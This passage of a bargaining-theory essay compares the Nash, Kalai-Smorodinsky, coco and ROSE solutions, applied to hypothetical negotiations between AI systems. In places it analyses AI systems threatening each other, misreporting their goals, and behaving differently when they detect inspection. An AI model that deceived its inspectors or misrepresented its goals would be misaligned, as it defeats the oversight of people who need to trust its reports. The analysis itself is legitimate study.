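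*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives this limit for two versions of the game. In one, the parties are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk p that the talks will end for good, so 1 − p replaces d. Both versions approach the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but they use different utilities and disagreement points. With impatience, B's square root describes how B trades a larger share against a later one, and the disagreement point is what the parties receive while they keep bargaining. With breakdown, the square root describes B's attitude to risk, and the disagreement point is what they receive after the talks collapse. In a wage dispute, the disagreement point might be income during a strike in the first version and what is left if the firm closes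 in the second.

A party's disagreement payoff in these games is different from its outside option, which is what it could get by walking out. Suppose two equally impatient, risk-neutral parties are dividing one unit, and A could leave and get 0.4 elsewhere while B would get nothing. If 0.4 were A's disagreement payoff, the Nash solution would give A 0.7. In the game, A gets about half, because B knows that A won't give up 0.5 to take 0.4. If A could get 0.6 elsewhere, it would get exactly 0.6 from the bargain. Binmore and colleagues note that economists who study wage talks commonly use the outside option as the disagreement point anyway. They also warn that small changes to the game can change the result. If a party can leave just after the other side refuses its offer, it can sometimes make a credible final offer, and the game then has several equilibria.

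The way a war might start could therefore affect the terms of peace between two armed AI systems. Suppose a war would be worth 0.4 to A and nothing to B. If war can start only when one side chooses it, and the two sides settle because they are impatient, A's military advantage does not increase its share. But if they settle mainly because war might break out by accident during the talks, the same advantage raises A's share to 0.7.

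### When one side is more patient

Now suppose that A discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and B at 3 per cent, and that both value their shares in proportion to size. As the time between offers shrinks, A's share approaches

0.03 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 3/4.

At this split, both sides lose the same amount from delay, since 1 per cent of 0.75 equals 3 per cent of 0.25. At an even split, B would lose three times as much as A, so B would give way. With B's square-root utility from the running example, A's share rises from 0.667 to 0.857.

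This is a weighted Nash solution, in which the more patient party has the larger weight. We can also write it as an ordinary Nash solution, because B would make the same choices between amounts and dates if it discounted at 1 per cent and its utility were the cube root of its share. The Nash product is then x(1 − x)^(1/3), which also peaks at x = 3/4. This formula gives the parties equal weight, but B's utility function now includes the effect of its impatience. The fact that bargaining leads to *a* Nash solution is therefore weak evidence that it is impartial.

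A shared risk of breakdown makes the split more even. Suppose the talks have a 10 per cent chance per year of collapsing and leaving both parties with nothing. Each year of delay now reduces the value of a deal by about 11 per cent for A and about 13 per cent for B, and A's share falls from 0.75 to 0.542.

Delay might instead cost each party a fixed amount per round. Rubinstein showed that the first proposer then gets everything if its cost is lower. Say A proposes first and loses 0.01 per round, while B loses 0.02. When A proposes, B will accept 0.02 less than it could get by proposing in the next round. When B proposes, A will accept only 0.01 less than it could get by proposing in the round after. Each further pair of rounds they consider therefore lowers the share B can hold out for by 0.01, until B is left with nothing. None of the three rules would recommend this outcome, which is the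 same however small the difference in costs is.

### Patience in AI systems

Even if an AI system doesn't feel impatient, it could discount future benefits because of its training objective, its operator's deadlines, or the chance that someone will shut it down or replace it before the benefits arrive. A system that expects to be replaced next year has a strong reason to settle quickly, so it would tend to concede to one that expects to stay in use. If the parties anticipate this, a developer can improve its system's bargaining position by promising it a long deployment.

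Software can also make offers very quickly, which removes the advantage of going first but can leave the outcome undetermined. Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar that the parties can divide only into whole cents. If d is above 0.99, waiting one round costs less than a cent, so a party can credibly refuse an offer that falls a cent short of what it expected, whatever it expected. Any division can therefore be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think real bargaining is usually not like this, because the cost of a round is large compared with the smallest unit of money. That is plausible for people, but two programs that exchange an offer every second and discount at 3 per cent a year lose only about a billionth of the value per round. If they deal in whole cents, the game doesn't determine the terms of any contract worth less than about $10 million.

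The result also fails with three parties. In an example due to Shaked, three parties take turns proposing, and any division can be an equilibrium if d is at least one half. Suppose everyone expects equal thirds, but one party proposes more for itself. Everyone then expects the whole unit to go to another party that was offered less than half. That party refuses, because getting the whole unit a round later is worth at least half a unit now, so the proposer gains nothing by asking for more. Expectations of this kind can support any other division too.

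AI systems in conflict would also be taking actions that affect each other while they negotiated. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that Rubinstein's game leaves out any relationship between the parties beyond the bargain. If the parties also play a game against each other until they agree, there can again be many equilibria.

### Nash's demand game

Nash's own game has a single round, in which each party demands a payoff without knowing the other's demand. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. The game suits parties who can bind themselves to a final demand.

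Every efficient division is an equilibrium of this game. If A expects B to demand 0.4 of the resource, A's best reply is to demand 0.6, and if B expects A to demand 0.6, B's best reply is to demand 0.4. Failure can be an equilibrium too, since if both demand everything, neither can gain by changing its demand alone. Treutlein also finds many equilibria among agents who cooperate without communicating. He proves that the Nash solution can be an equilibrium between them, in a sense that allows one agent's choice to be evidence about another's, but so can any outcome that all of them prefer to the equilibrium without cooperation. These agents never make offers, so it is also unclear what disagreement would mean for them.

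Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making both parties slightly unsure about what is feasible. Suppose A and B don't know exactly how much computing time there will be, but they agree on the probability that any pair of demands will fit. A party that demands more gets more if the demands fit, but makes it less likely that they will.

At an even split, another hundredth of the resource is worth about 2 per cent of A's utility but only 1 per cent of B's. Demanding it adds the same risk of disagreement whichever party does so. So A should demand more if B's demand is only just worth the risk, and B should demand less if A's is only just worth it. Neither has reason to change its demand only when A gets two-thirds of the resource, where the two percentages are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, any equilibrium that gives the parties some chance of agreeing approaches this point,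 which is the Nash solution.

The result depends on both sides being uncertain about the same thing and agreeing on the odds. Two AI systems may know exactly how much there is to divide without knowing what each other will demand, and the result doesn't cover that kind of uncertainty. It also doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which both demand everything.

Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) simplifies the idea further. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. Two identical parties split the surplus equally, and a party more risk-averse than its opponent gets less. Unlike alternating offers, this game still has a single equilibrium with more than two parties, and n identical parties get 1/n each.

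### A procedure for Kalai-Smorodinsky

Strategic bargaining can also lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but this requires more elaborate games. Hervé Moulin designed one in 1984 in which two parties bid probabilities for the right to propose first. The higher bidder makes a proposal, and if the other party rejects it, that party makes a counterproposal. If the first proposer rejects the counterproposal, both parties get their disagreement payoffs. If the first proposer accepts it, a referee holds a lottery that carries out the counterproposal with a probability equal to the winning bid and otherwise gives both parties their disagreement payoffs.

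Suppose A wins the running example's auction with a bid of p. B can reject A's proposal and ask for the whole resource. A has no reason to refuse, since it gets nothing either way. Rejecting A's proposal would give B its best payoff with probability p, so A must offer B at least a fraction p of that payoff. Bidding higher therefore means promising the other side more. If the winning bid is 0.5, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.5, so B would rather have won. At 0.7, A gets 0.51 and B gets 0.7, so A would rather have lost. Winning and losing are equally good for both parties only at 0.618, where each gets the same fraction of its best payoff.

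The best payoffs affect the outcome because a party that rejects a proposal can ask for everything. Binmore and colleagues object that it is unclear how far an "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining. The objection seems right if we want to predict what parties will do on their own, because few would invent this procedure. Parties could still adopt it deliberately if they trusted a referee to run a lottery that might destroy the deal. But as with van Damme's procedure for settling disputes between rules, whoever designs the procedure determines which rule the parties end up with.

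### Conventions that survive mistakes

The games so far assume two parties who reason perfectly. Other models assume large populations whose members bargain repeatedly. Members usually choose the best reply to what the other side has been doing, but sometimes deviate. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time at whichever convention is hardest for such deviations to overturn. Peyton Young found in 1993 that this process leads to the Nash solution in the demand game. In 1998 he found that it leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in contract games, where the parties get nothing unless both name exactly the same division.

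Hwang, Lim and colleagues show in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that the result for contract games depends on the kind of deviation.

| | All deviations equally likely | Costlier deviations rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Parties may deviate in either direction | Kalai-Smorodinsky | A new "Logit" solution |
| Parties deviate only by asking for more | Nash | Kalai (equal gains) |

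In the top left case, suppose a population of A's and a population of B's have settled on some division of the running example's resource. The quickest way to upset this convention is for some A's to ask for nothing by mistake, which tempts the B's to ask for everything. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky convention, 38.2 per cent of the A's must make this mistake before the B's do better by switching. Under the Nash convention, 36.6 per cent are enough, because the B's give up less by switching. The Kalai-Smorodinsky convention is the hardest to overturn because neither side is especially easy to tempt away.

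If parties deviate only by asking for more, neither side is ever offered far more than the convention gives it. The convention is then most easily overturned when many people on one side ask for slightly more, until the other side does better by giving in. How many it takes depends on the percentage of its payoff that the other side would lose by conceding. The most stable convention is the Nash solution, where this percentage is the same for both sides.

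If each side also deviates less often when it has more to lose, the side with the lower payoff deviates more often. The most stable convention is then the one that makes that side as well off as possible, which gives equal gains. This requires a common scale for the parties' payoffs, which in this model comes from how often each side deviates. But that scale measures behaviour, and there is no obvious reason to count a party that deviates less often as having gained more.

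The Logit solution is a reason not to read fairness into these results. It can give a player less when that player's best possible payoff rises, a property few people would choose as an axiom. Suppose A and B divide something along a straight frontier and each can get at most 1. The Logit solution gives each 0.5. If A's best possible payoff rises to 1.1, A gets only 0.471, because fewer mistakes by players in B's role are now enough to tempt players in A's role away from a convention that suits them.

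To find out how people deviate, Hwang and colleagues had 100 participants play a contract game for 200 rounds. Participants knew their own payoffs and what the other side had chosen, but not the other side's payoffs. They chose the best reply more than 90 per cent of the time. In 844 of the 1,012 deviations, they asked for more, and participants with less at stake deviated more often. This pattern leads to equal gains in the long run, but the experiment was too short to test that prediction directly, and three of its five sessions settled on the Nash division. In three pilot sessions where participants could see each other's payoffs, all the groups quickly settled on equal gains, perhaps because they were following a norm from outside the experiment.

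These models could apply to large numbers of software agents that negotiate contracts every day and learn from the results. The agents might deviate because they explore during training or misread an offer, and there is no particular reason to expect their deviations to follow the human pattern. Two powerful systems that bargain once over something irreplaceable would have no such history to learn from.

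### Norms that are cheap to enforce

Societies also keep agreements in place by punishing people who break them. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, works out which division takes the least enforcement. In his opening example, two people can make something worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for $0.60. If the norm gives one of them only $0.30, it takes a penalty of $0.30 to deter that person from stealing. An equal split needs a penalty of only $0.10, the least of any division.

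The answer changes if the penalty takes a different form.

| What happens to a party that tries to take more | Cheapest norm | A's share in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| It pays a fixed sum of money | Equal money split | 0.5 |
| It runs a fixed risk of getting nothing | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 |
| It runs a risk that grows with the amount it tries to take | Nash | 0.667 |

If the risk is fixed, a party that breaks the norm may as well try to take everything, so its incentive to break the norm depends on how its agreed payoff compares with its best possible one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky division holds if the risk is at least 38.2 per cent, whereas the Nash division requires 42.3 per cent to deter B. If the risk starts at zero and grows with the amount a party tries to take, small thefts are the main temptation. The risk must then rise by 1.5 percentage points for each extra hundredth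 of the resource under the Nash division, and by 1.62 points to deter A under the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

Tatur also works out which divisions could take the fewest resources to enforce under some form of enforcement that treats both parties alike. In the running example, A's share could be anything from 0.5 to 0.707. This range excludes 0.75, which maximises the sum of the two utilities, but includes A's share under all three rules in the table.

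When enforcement affects the parties differently, the norm that is easiest to enforce also treats them differently. In the opening example, if the second person must spend $0.05 to steal the unfinished product and the first can steal it for free, the division that is easiest to enforce gives $0.525 to the first and $0.475 to the second. By the same logic, a group of AI developers that adopted whichever norm was easiest to enforce would give slightly more to the system that found it easier to cheat.

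## Can a party improve its share by threats or by misreporting its goals?

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Kalai solutions all measure gains from the disagreement point, regardless of how that point came about. Suppose A in the running example becomes able to damage something B already owns without losing anything itself, and makes a binding commitment to do so if the talks fail. B's disagreement payoff drops from 0 to −0.5, while A's stays at 0.

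| | A's share without the threat | A's share with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.811 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.699 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | 0.618 | 0.866 |

Each rule is still formally impartial, in that it would favour B if B had the weapon instead. But when coercion sets the starting point, even an impartial rule gives a result that reflects the coercion. A's share rises most under the equal-gains rule because B's escape from the damage counts as a gain of 0.5, which A's gain must match. It rises least under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because the threat also raises B's largest possible gain from 1 to 1.5, so any given gain for B is a smaller fraction of that maximum.

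### Where should the bargaining start?

Now suppose A and B are armed systems that can each keep the peace or attack. Their payoffs are in money, which they can freely transfer to each other.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |
| A attacks | 2, −4 | −3, −5 |

Peace gives the largest total, 10. As in the earlier cases with money payments, all three rules divide the surplus over the disagreement point equally, if Kalai's rule measures gains in money. So would any other efficient and symmetric rule that allows payoffs to be measured from the disagreement point, since the problem is then symmetric. The division therefore depends only on the disagreement point.

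| Starting point | Starting payoffs to A and B | Final division |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo, if it is peace | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Non-cooperative equilibrium | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Each side's guaranteed minimum | 1, −4 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Threats chosen to improve the settlement | −3, −5 | 6, 4 |
| Each party in the other's absence (assumed to be 3 and 4) | 3, 4 | 4.5, 5.5 |

The status quo is easy to observe, but using it as the disagreement point rewards a party that seizes something just before the talks begin. It may also differ from what would happen if the talks failed.

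The non-cooperative equilibrium is what the parties would do without an agreement if each maximised its own payoff. In this game, each does better by keeping the peace, whatever the other does. Other games have several equilibria that favour different parties, so the parties would also have to bargain over the starting point.

A can be sure of at least 1 by keeping the peace, while B can be sure only of −4. These two worst cases can't happen together, since A's requires that B attack a peaceful A and B's requires the reverse. Guaranteed minimums also ignore how much a party loses by hurting the other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, compare two games in which only the first party has a choice. In both, it can give each party 2 or push the second party down to 0. The first party loses nothing by doing this in one game and loses a great deal in the other.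 If bargaining starts from guaranteed minimums, the division is (3, 1) in both games, although the threat in the second game is hardly believable.

The last starting point is how well each party would do if the other didn't exist. It resembles Gauthier's rule that nobody may count what they have taken by making others worse off, and a party gains nothing from having weapons to use against the other. But it is often hard to estimate, and it fails when the parties are dividing something that either could have had alone. In the running example, each party would have all the computing time if the other didn't exist, so the starting point would be (1, 1), which no agreement can reach.

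### Threats as part of the game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to parties that can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if they don't agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the Nash solution. So each party chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement and doesn't expect to carry it out.

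In the war example, the four pairs of threats lead to these settlements:

| | B threatens only to keep the peace | B threatens to attack |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens only to keep the peace | 5, 5 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| A threatens to attack | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |

A does better by threatening to attack, whatever B threatens. B's best answer is to threaten an attack too, which gives B 4 instead of 2. They keep the peace, and B pays A 1 because war would leave B 10 worse off than peace and A only 8 worse off. More generally, when payoffs are in money, a threat that would lose its maker c and its target h if carried out is worth (h − c)/2 to its maker, provided the target cannot reduce its loss.

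Commitment is essential to this result. If the talks really did fail, A would do better to keep the peace than to attack, so B has reason to fear the threat only if A has bound itself. If both sides bind themselves and then fail to settle for some other reason, they have to fight a war that neither wanted. (Surrogate goals, which would redirect threats towards something the target doesn't otherwise care about, are meant to limit the damage from threats that are carried out.)

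### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai give a simple formula for the settlement when payoffs are in money. Ehud Kalai devised the equal-gains rule, and his co-author Adam Kalai is a computer scientist. They split every pair of payoffs into a part the parties share and a part they compete over:

(u_A, u_B) = ((u_A + u_B)/2, (u_A + u_B)/2) + ((u_A − u_B)/2, (u_B − u_A)/2).

In the first part, the parties have identical interests, so they should choose whatever gives the highest payoff. The second part is a zero-sum game, in which one party's gain is the other's loss. Its value is the payoff that one party can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the results of the two parts.

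In the war example, the shared part is at most 5 each. A can guarantee a lead of at least 2 over B by attacking, and B can limit that lead to 2 by attacking as well. B transfers half of this lead, 1, to A, so the coco value is (6, 4).

The formula also applies to conflicts without violence. In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two vendors can sell hot dogs at a beach with 100 customers or an airport with 40. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. The first vendor earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. Together they earn the most, $240, if the second takes the beach and the first goes to the airport. The coco value is $95 for the first and $145 for the second, so the second pays the first $55 to stay away from the beach. The first vendor's threat to go to the beach is credible without any commitment, because without a deal each vendor would do better there whatever the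 other did. In the war example, by contrast, A threatens something it would rather not do.

Earlier theorists used different rules to turn threats into settlements. Nash used his own solution, Howard Raiffa used equal gains, and Ehud Kalai and Rosenthal used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kalai and Kalai show that with two parties and money payments, all three rules give the coco value. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) extends the theory to larger groups, and its solution for two parties is also the coco value.

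*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) defines a similar decomposition for solutions to ordinary bargaining problems and turns it into an axiom. Only the Nash solution satisfies both this axiom and scale invariance. This fits the earlier finding that the Nash agreement gives both parties equal gains when their utilities are converted at the frontier's rate of exchange. The theorem is another derivation of the Nash solution, but it doesn't make the solution any less sensitive to threats.

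### Should more options always help?

The argument for the coco value rests on the axiom that a party can't lose by having more options, which many people would accept at first sight. When both parties know the whole game, the argument uses four other axioms. The parties must reach the largest total payoff. Adding a constant to someone's payoffs must add the same constant to their share. A party that gets more than the other in every outcome must not receive a smaller share. Adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones must not change the shares.

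We can follow the proof in the war example. Suppose A could only attack, and B had an extra option that gave A 6 and B 4. A would then finish at least 2 ahead of B whatever B did, so A's share would have to be at least 2 larger. The largest total would be 10, so A would get at least 6. Now let A keep the peace as well. Having this choice can't hurt A, so it still gets at least 6. Then remove B's extra option. Losing it can't help B, and the largest total is still 10, so A still gets at least 6. The same argument with the roles reversed gives B at least 4.

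In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, rejects the step in which A regains the option of peace. Diffractor would make concessions to an opponent that was unavoidably locked into attacking, but it doesn't follow that one should concede as much to an opponent that can choose not to attack. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can expect others to swerve, but a driver who could turn has to swerve some of the time.

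Diffractor's main worry is that the coco value rewards parties for inventing threats. A party that invents a way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to itself can collect $500 for not using it. Both sides would therefore spend resources on inventing worse threats, even if nobody ever carried one out.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example in which dropping it also has bad effects. Two neighbours share a lawn. Whoever waters it gains 1, and the other gains 5. The coco value gives each 3, so the one who waters is paid 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still water the lawn without being paid, since 1 is better than nothing. If that were the settlement, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5, so each would have an incentive to break their own sprinkler first.

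So a rule that keeps the axiom rewards parties for acquiring weapons, while one that drops it can reward them for disabling themselves. Kalai and Kalai also accept that their answer depends on the setting. If one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just enjoys the view, a charge for watering seems unfair, even though the payoffs are the same. We may need to know who owns the lawn to tell a threat from a fair price, and the utilities don't include that information.

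### Rules that reward threats less

Diffractor first tried changing the starting point so that, if talks fail, the parties fall back on a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan that neither wants to leave on its own, and it can use a shared random signal, much as drivers use traffic lights. The parties divide the surplus over this plan equally. In the war example, the fallback is peace and the division is (5, 5).

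Diffractor points out two big problems. Many games have a wide range of correlated equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a coalition should expect to get, because that depends on whether the others would unite against it, fight each other or form teams of their own.

One commenter argued that a party free to choose its whole policy in advance may have good reason to include a hostile response, so the hypothetical behind the coco value isn't absurd. The commenter also noted that an equilibrium fallback gives parties an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. In the war example, suppose A's developers train it to value attacking as if it were worth an extra 5. Attacking becomes A's best move whatever B does, while B's best reply is still peace, so the fallback is (7, −4). A's settlement rises from 5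 to 10.5. Under the coco value it would rise from 6 to 8.5, so in this case the equilibrium fallback, which was designed to discourage threats, gives A a larger reward for becoming aggressive.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. A coin decides which party has the initiative. That party commits to a move, on the assumption that the other would otherwise respond in its own interest. It then pays the other just enough to do what is best for the two of them together. The most that A can extract in this way is

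S_A = max over A's moves of (the largest total given that move − the most B could get for itself).

The party without the initiative pays the first party to switch to the best joint plan, and keeps the rest. If T is the largest total available, averaging over the coin toss gives A

½T + ½(S_A − S_B).

In the war example, if A commits to peace, the largest total payoff is 10 and B could get 5, so A can extract 5. If A commits to attacking, the largest total is −2 and B could get −4, so A can extract only 2. A therefore does better by committing to peace. B can also extract 5, so the ROSE value is (5, 5). A device that harmed B by the same amount whatever B did would reduce the total and B's best payoff equally, so it would give A no advantage.

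The ROSE value can also be applied without money. At a ROSE point, both parties fall short of their best payoffs by equal amounts, once those amounts are converted at the frontier's rate of exchange. In the running example, A gets 0.556 of the resource. That share doesn't change when A threatens to reduce B's disagreement payoff to −0.5, because each party's best payoff is still 1. The disagreement point affects the ROSE value only when it limits how much a party could ask for. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so the parties may still have to choose between them.

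The ROSE value drops the axiom that more options always help, except for the party with the initiative. This can hurt honest traders. One commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker about one cent, which doesn't cover the ingredients. The baker could agree on a price before baking, but a rule that pays almost nothing for finished work will discourage some useful work along with the threats. If the baker and the customer can each insist on a price, the ROSE value sets it halfway between their valuations, so the result depends on which moves the game includes.

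The ROSE value is also vulnerable to threats that depend on what the target does. Suppose B in the war example could also hand over 4, for payoffs of (9, 1), and A builds a device that destroys B unless B does so. When A has the initiative, it can now extract 9 instead of 5, and its ROSE value rises from 5 to 7. Making the device more destructive wouldn't raise that value further, so A gains more from finding the right condition than from making the threat crueler. Diffractor has since reported a candidate that avoids this problem, but described it as unfinished.

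Diffractor's first version for more than two parties could also give a party less than it could guarantee alone. In the example that exposed this, the members of a shared house bargain with a bomb, a player that loses 1 if it doesn't explode. The rule gave the bomb almost −1, so it would do better by exploding. A revised version gives every party at least what it could guarantee alone.

### Lying about preferences

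A party can also change the outcome by misdescribing what it wants. In the running example, B's true utility is √(1 − x). If B claims that its utility rises in proportion to its share, the reported problem is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both divide the resource equally. Under Kalai's rule, B can get more than half by understating its gains.

| | B's share if honest | What B could claim instead | B's share after the claim |
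|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | Utility of 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.382 | Utility of 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | 0.382 | Utility of ½(1 − x) | 0.667 |

When two parties divide a single resource under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and neither can claim to enjoy risk, each does best to claim that it is risk-neutral, whatever the other claims. This means reporting that its utility is proportional to its share. Of the allowed reports, this one gives the largest percentage rise in utility from another hundredth of the resource, which increases the party's share under the Nash solution. It also makes any given share worth the smallest fraction of the party's best payoff, which increases its share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If both parties report strategically, they divide the resource equally, and risk aversion no longer reduces anyone's share.

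B would do worse if it went further and claimed to enjoy risk. Either rule would then give it a coin toss for the whole resource, which is worth only 0.5 to B. B would have got a utility of 0.577 under the Nash solution by reporting honestly.

Lying does more damage when there are several goods. Suppose A and B must divide some computing time and some memory. All the computing time is worth 0.8 to A and all the memory is worth 0.2, while B's values are the reverse. If both are honest, A takes the computing time, B takes the memory, and each gets 0.8. B can gain by claiming to value computing time at 0.6 and memory at 0.4. The Nash solution then gives B a sixth of the computing time as well as all the memory, and its true utility rises to 0.833. But if A also lies, claiming to value computing time at 0.4 and memory at 0.6, then A appears to prefer memory and B appears to prefer computing time.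 Each gets the good it values less, for a true utility of 0.2.

Kalai's rule has no comparable stopping point. If B reports its utility as a tenth of 1 − x instead of half, its share rises to 0.909. A can respond by dividing its reported utilities by ten, and the parties could continue indefinitely, since only the ratio of their scales matters. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would create the opposite incentive, to exaggerate them.

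Parties can lie about their disagreement payoffs too. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for $40 and a distributor can sell it for $50. If they are honest and split the profit, the price is $45 and each earns $5. By claiming a cost of $48, the manufacturer raises the price to $49 and earns $9. But if the distributor also claims that it can sell the item for only $42, trade appears unprofitable and both earn nothing. Kalai and Kalai cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that, in general, every negotiation procedure will sometimes miss a profitable trade when costs and returns are private.

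Under some procedures, neither party gains by misreporting its goals. One is to toss a coin and give the winner its favourite outcome. In the running example, though, an even split would be better for B than the coin toss and no worse for A.

### Can inspection keep AI systems honest?

The Myerson-Satterthwaite problem arises because the parties' information stays private. Kalai and Kalai avoid it by assuming that the relevant payoffs become observable after the deal. The manufacturer and the distributor can then share the actual profit, whatever they claimed beforehand. In real joint ventures, both sides need accountants to verify the profit. The method also doesn't work for purely private values, such as a collector's pleasure in a work of art.

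An AI system's goals might be easier to check, because another party could examine its code and training records. If the examiner could read B's utility function, B could no longer pass off √(1 − x) as 1 − x. But modern AI systems are neural networks, whose goals are not written down as a utility function. An examiner would have to infer them from the network's internals or its behaviour, and a system that detected the examination might behave differently. The examiner would also need to know that the inspected system was the one bargaining.

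Inspection could help in a narrower way when the parties disagree about facts, such as who would win a fight. Kalai and Kalai describe two professional wrestlers who compete for a $1,000 prize and can earn a joint $500 bonus by choreographing a good show. The fair side payment depends on who would win a real match, and both may claim to be stronger. They can settle this with a private practice match, then put on the show and split the money, with $1,250 going to the winner of the practice match and $250 to the loser. Two armed AI systems could similarly agree to base a settlement on a simulated war, if they trusted the simulation and were willing to reveal what they could do.

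Even with perfect inspection of B's preferences, B could still understate its gains under Kalai's rule, because those preferences don't show how large the gains are.

A developer could change the system's goals instead of misreporting them. Suppose B's developer has the square-root utility but builds a negotiating agent that is truly risk-neutral. Inspection would confirm the agent's preferences, and the Nash solution would give it half of the computing time instead of a third. To prevent this, the rule would have to use the developer's preferences, or those the system had before anyone expected it to bargain. Both would be harder to verify than the negotiating agent's current preferences.

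Letting AI systems fully inspect each other would make it harder for them to lie about their goals, but it would also make their threats more effective. In the war example, B needn't give A anything unless it believes that A has bound itself to attack. If B can read A's code and find that commitment, the threat becomes credible.

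## Which rule do people and language models follow?

A rule helps two parties coordinate only if each expects the other to use it. A proof could create that expectation, but custom more often does. Two people who must divide $100 without talking, and who get nothing unless their claims match, will probably both write down $50. Economists call an outcome a focal point when parties expect each other to choose it because it stands out. If most people leaned towards one of the three rules, that rule might be focal whatever the merits of its axioms.

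Human habits could also affect AI systems that never deal with a person. Language models learn from text people wrote, including a great deal about haggling and sharing, so models from different companies may have picked up similar expectations.

### Dividing money and chips

In 1974 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people, ten pairs in each of three conditions. The first ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. The next ten also divided a dollar, but one person could receive at most 60 cents. Because the cap lowers that person's best payoff, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped person 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. All ten pairs still split the dollar equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

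The last ten pairs divided chips that were worth twice as much money to one person as to the other. If money stands in for utility, scale invariance implies that the exchange rate shouldn't matter, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both divide the chips equally. Every pair gave two-thirds of the chips to the person whose chips were worth less, so both people earned the same amount. Of the three rules, only Kalai's, with gains measured in money, fits all thirty agreements.

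A defender of the Nash solution could reply that its axioms concern utility, which nobody had measured. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf addressed this in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each person could win only one prize, and their share of the tickets was their chance of winning it. Since each person either won the prize or got nothing, we can set their utility at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Their chance of winning then measures their utility, whatever their attitude to risk. On this scale, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each person half of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

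In some of the games, one person's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. When each knew only their own prize, they agreed on a nearly even split of the tickets. When both knew both prizes, agreements shifted substantially in favour of the person with the smaller prize. A split of 75 to 25 would have equalised their expected winnings. Knowing both prizes doesn't change the set of feasible utilities, so neither solution can explain the shift. It did give the parties a common scale for comparing their winnings, which many of them used.

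Roth and Keith Murnighan later ran a similar experiment with prizes of $20 and $5. When the person with the smaller prize knew both amounts, agreements clustered around 50-50, which equalises chances, and 80-20, which equalises expected money. So even people who all favour equality can have two focal points, because they may disagree about what to equalise.

Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg tested the axioms in 2020 with free-form bargaining, in which people could make whatever offers they liked. Their data supported efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly.

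The most common agreement was to divide the money equally, which isn't the same as dividing the gains equally. Suppose two people have $100 to divide, and if they disagree the first gets $60 and the second gets nothing. Equal gains would give them $80 and $20. An equal division gives each $50, which leaves the first person worse off than with no deal. A significant fraction of the agreements in the experiment left someone worse off in this way, which all three rules forbid. A rule called deal-me-out came closest to the data on average. It divides the money equally unless someone could get more than half by walking away, in which case that person gets exactly what walking away would give them, $60 in this example. Rubinstein's alternating-offers game predicts the same division when people have outside options.

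### Needs and tastes

In 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to judge how twelve grapefruits and twelve avocados should be divided between two other people, Jones and Smith, who care only about getting a certain vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit. Smith should therefore have all the avocados, so only the grapefruits are in dispute.

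| Grapefruits to Jones | Jones's vitamin | Smith's vitamin | Rules that select this division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 mg | 800 mg | Kalai (equal milligrams), Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| 9 | 900 mg | 750 mg | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, if disagreement means an even split of the fruit |
| 12 | 1,200 mg | 600 mg | Nash, largest sum |

The first and last rows assume that neither gets any fruit if they disagree. Kalai's rule also selects 8 grapefruits if disagreement means an even split, because each would then start with 600 milligrams.

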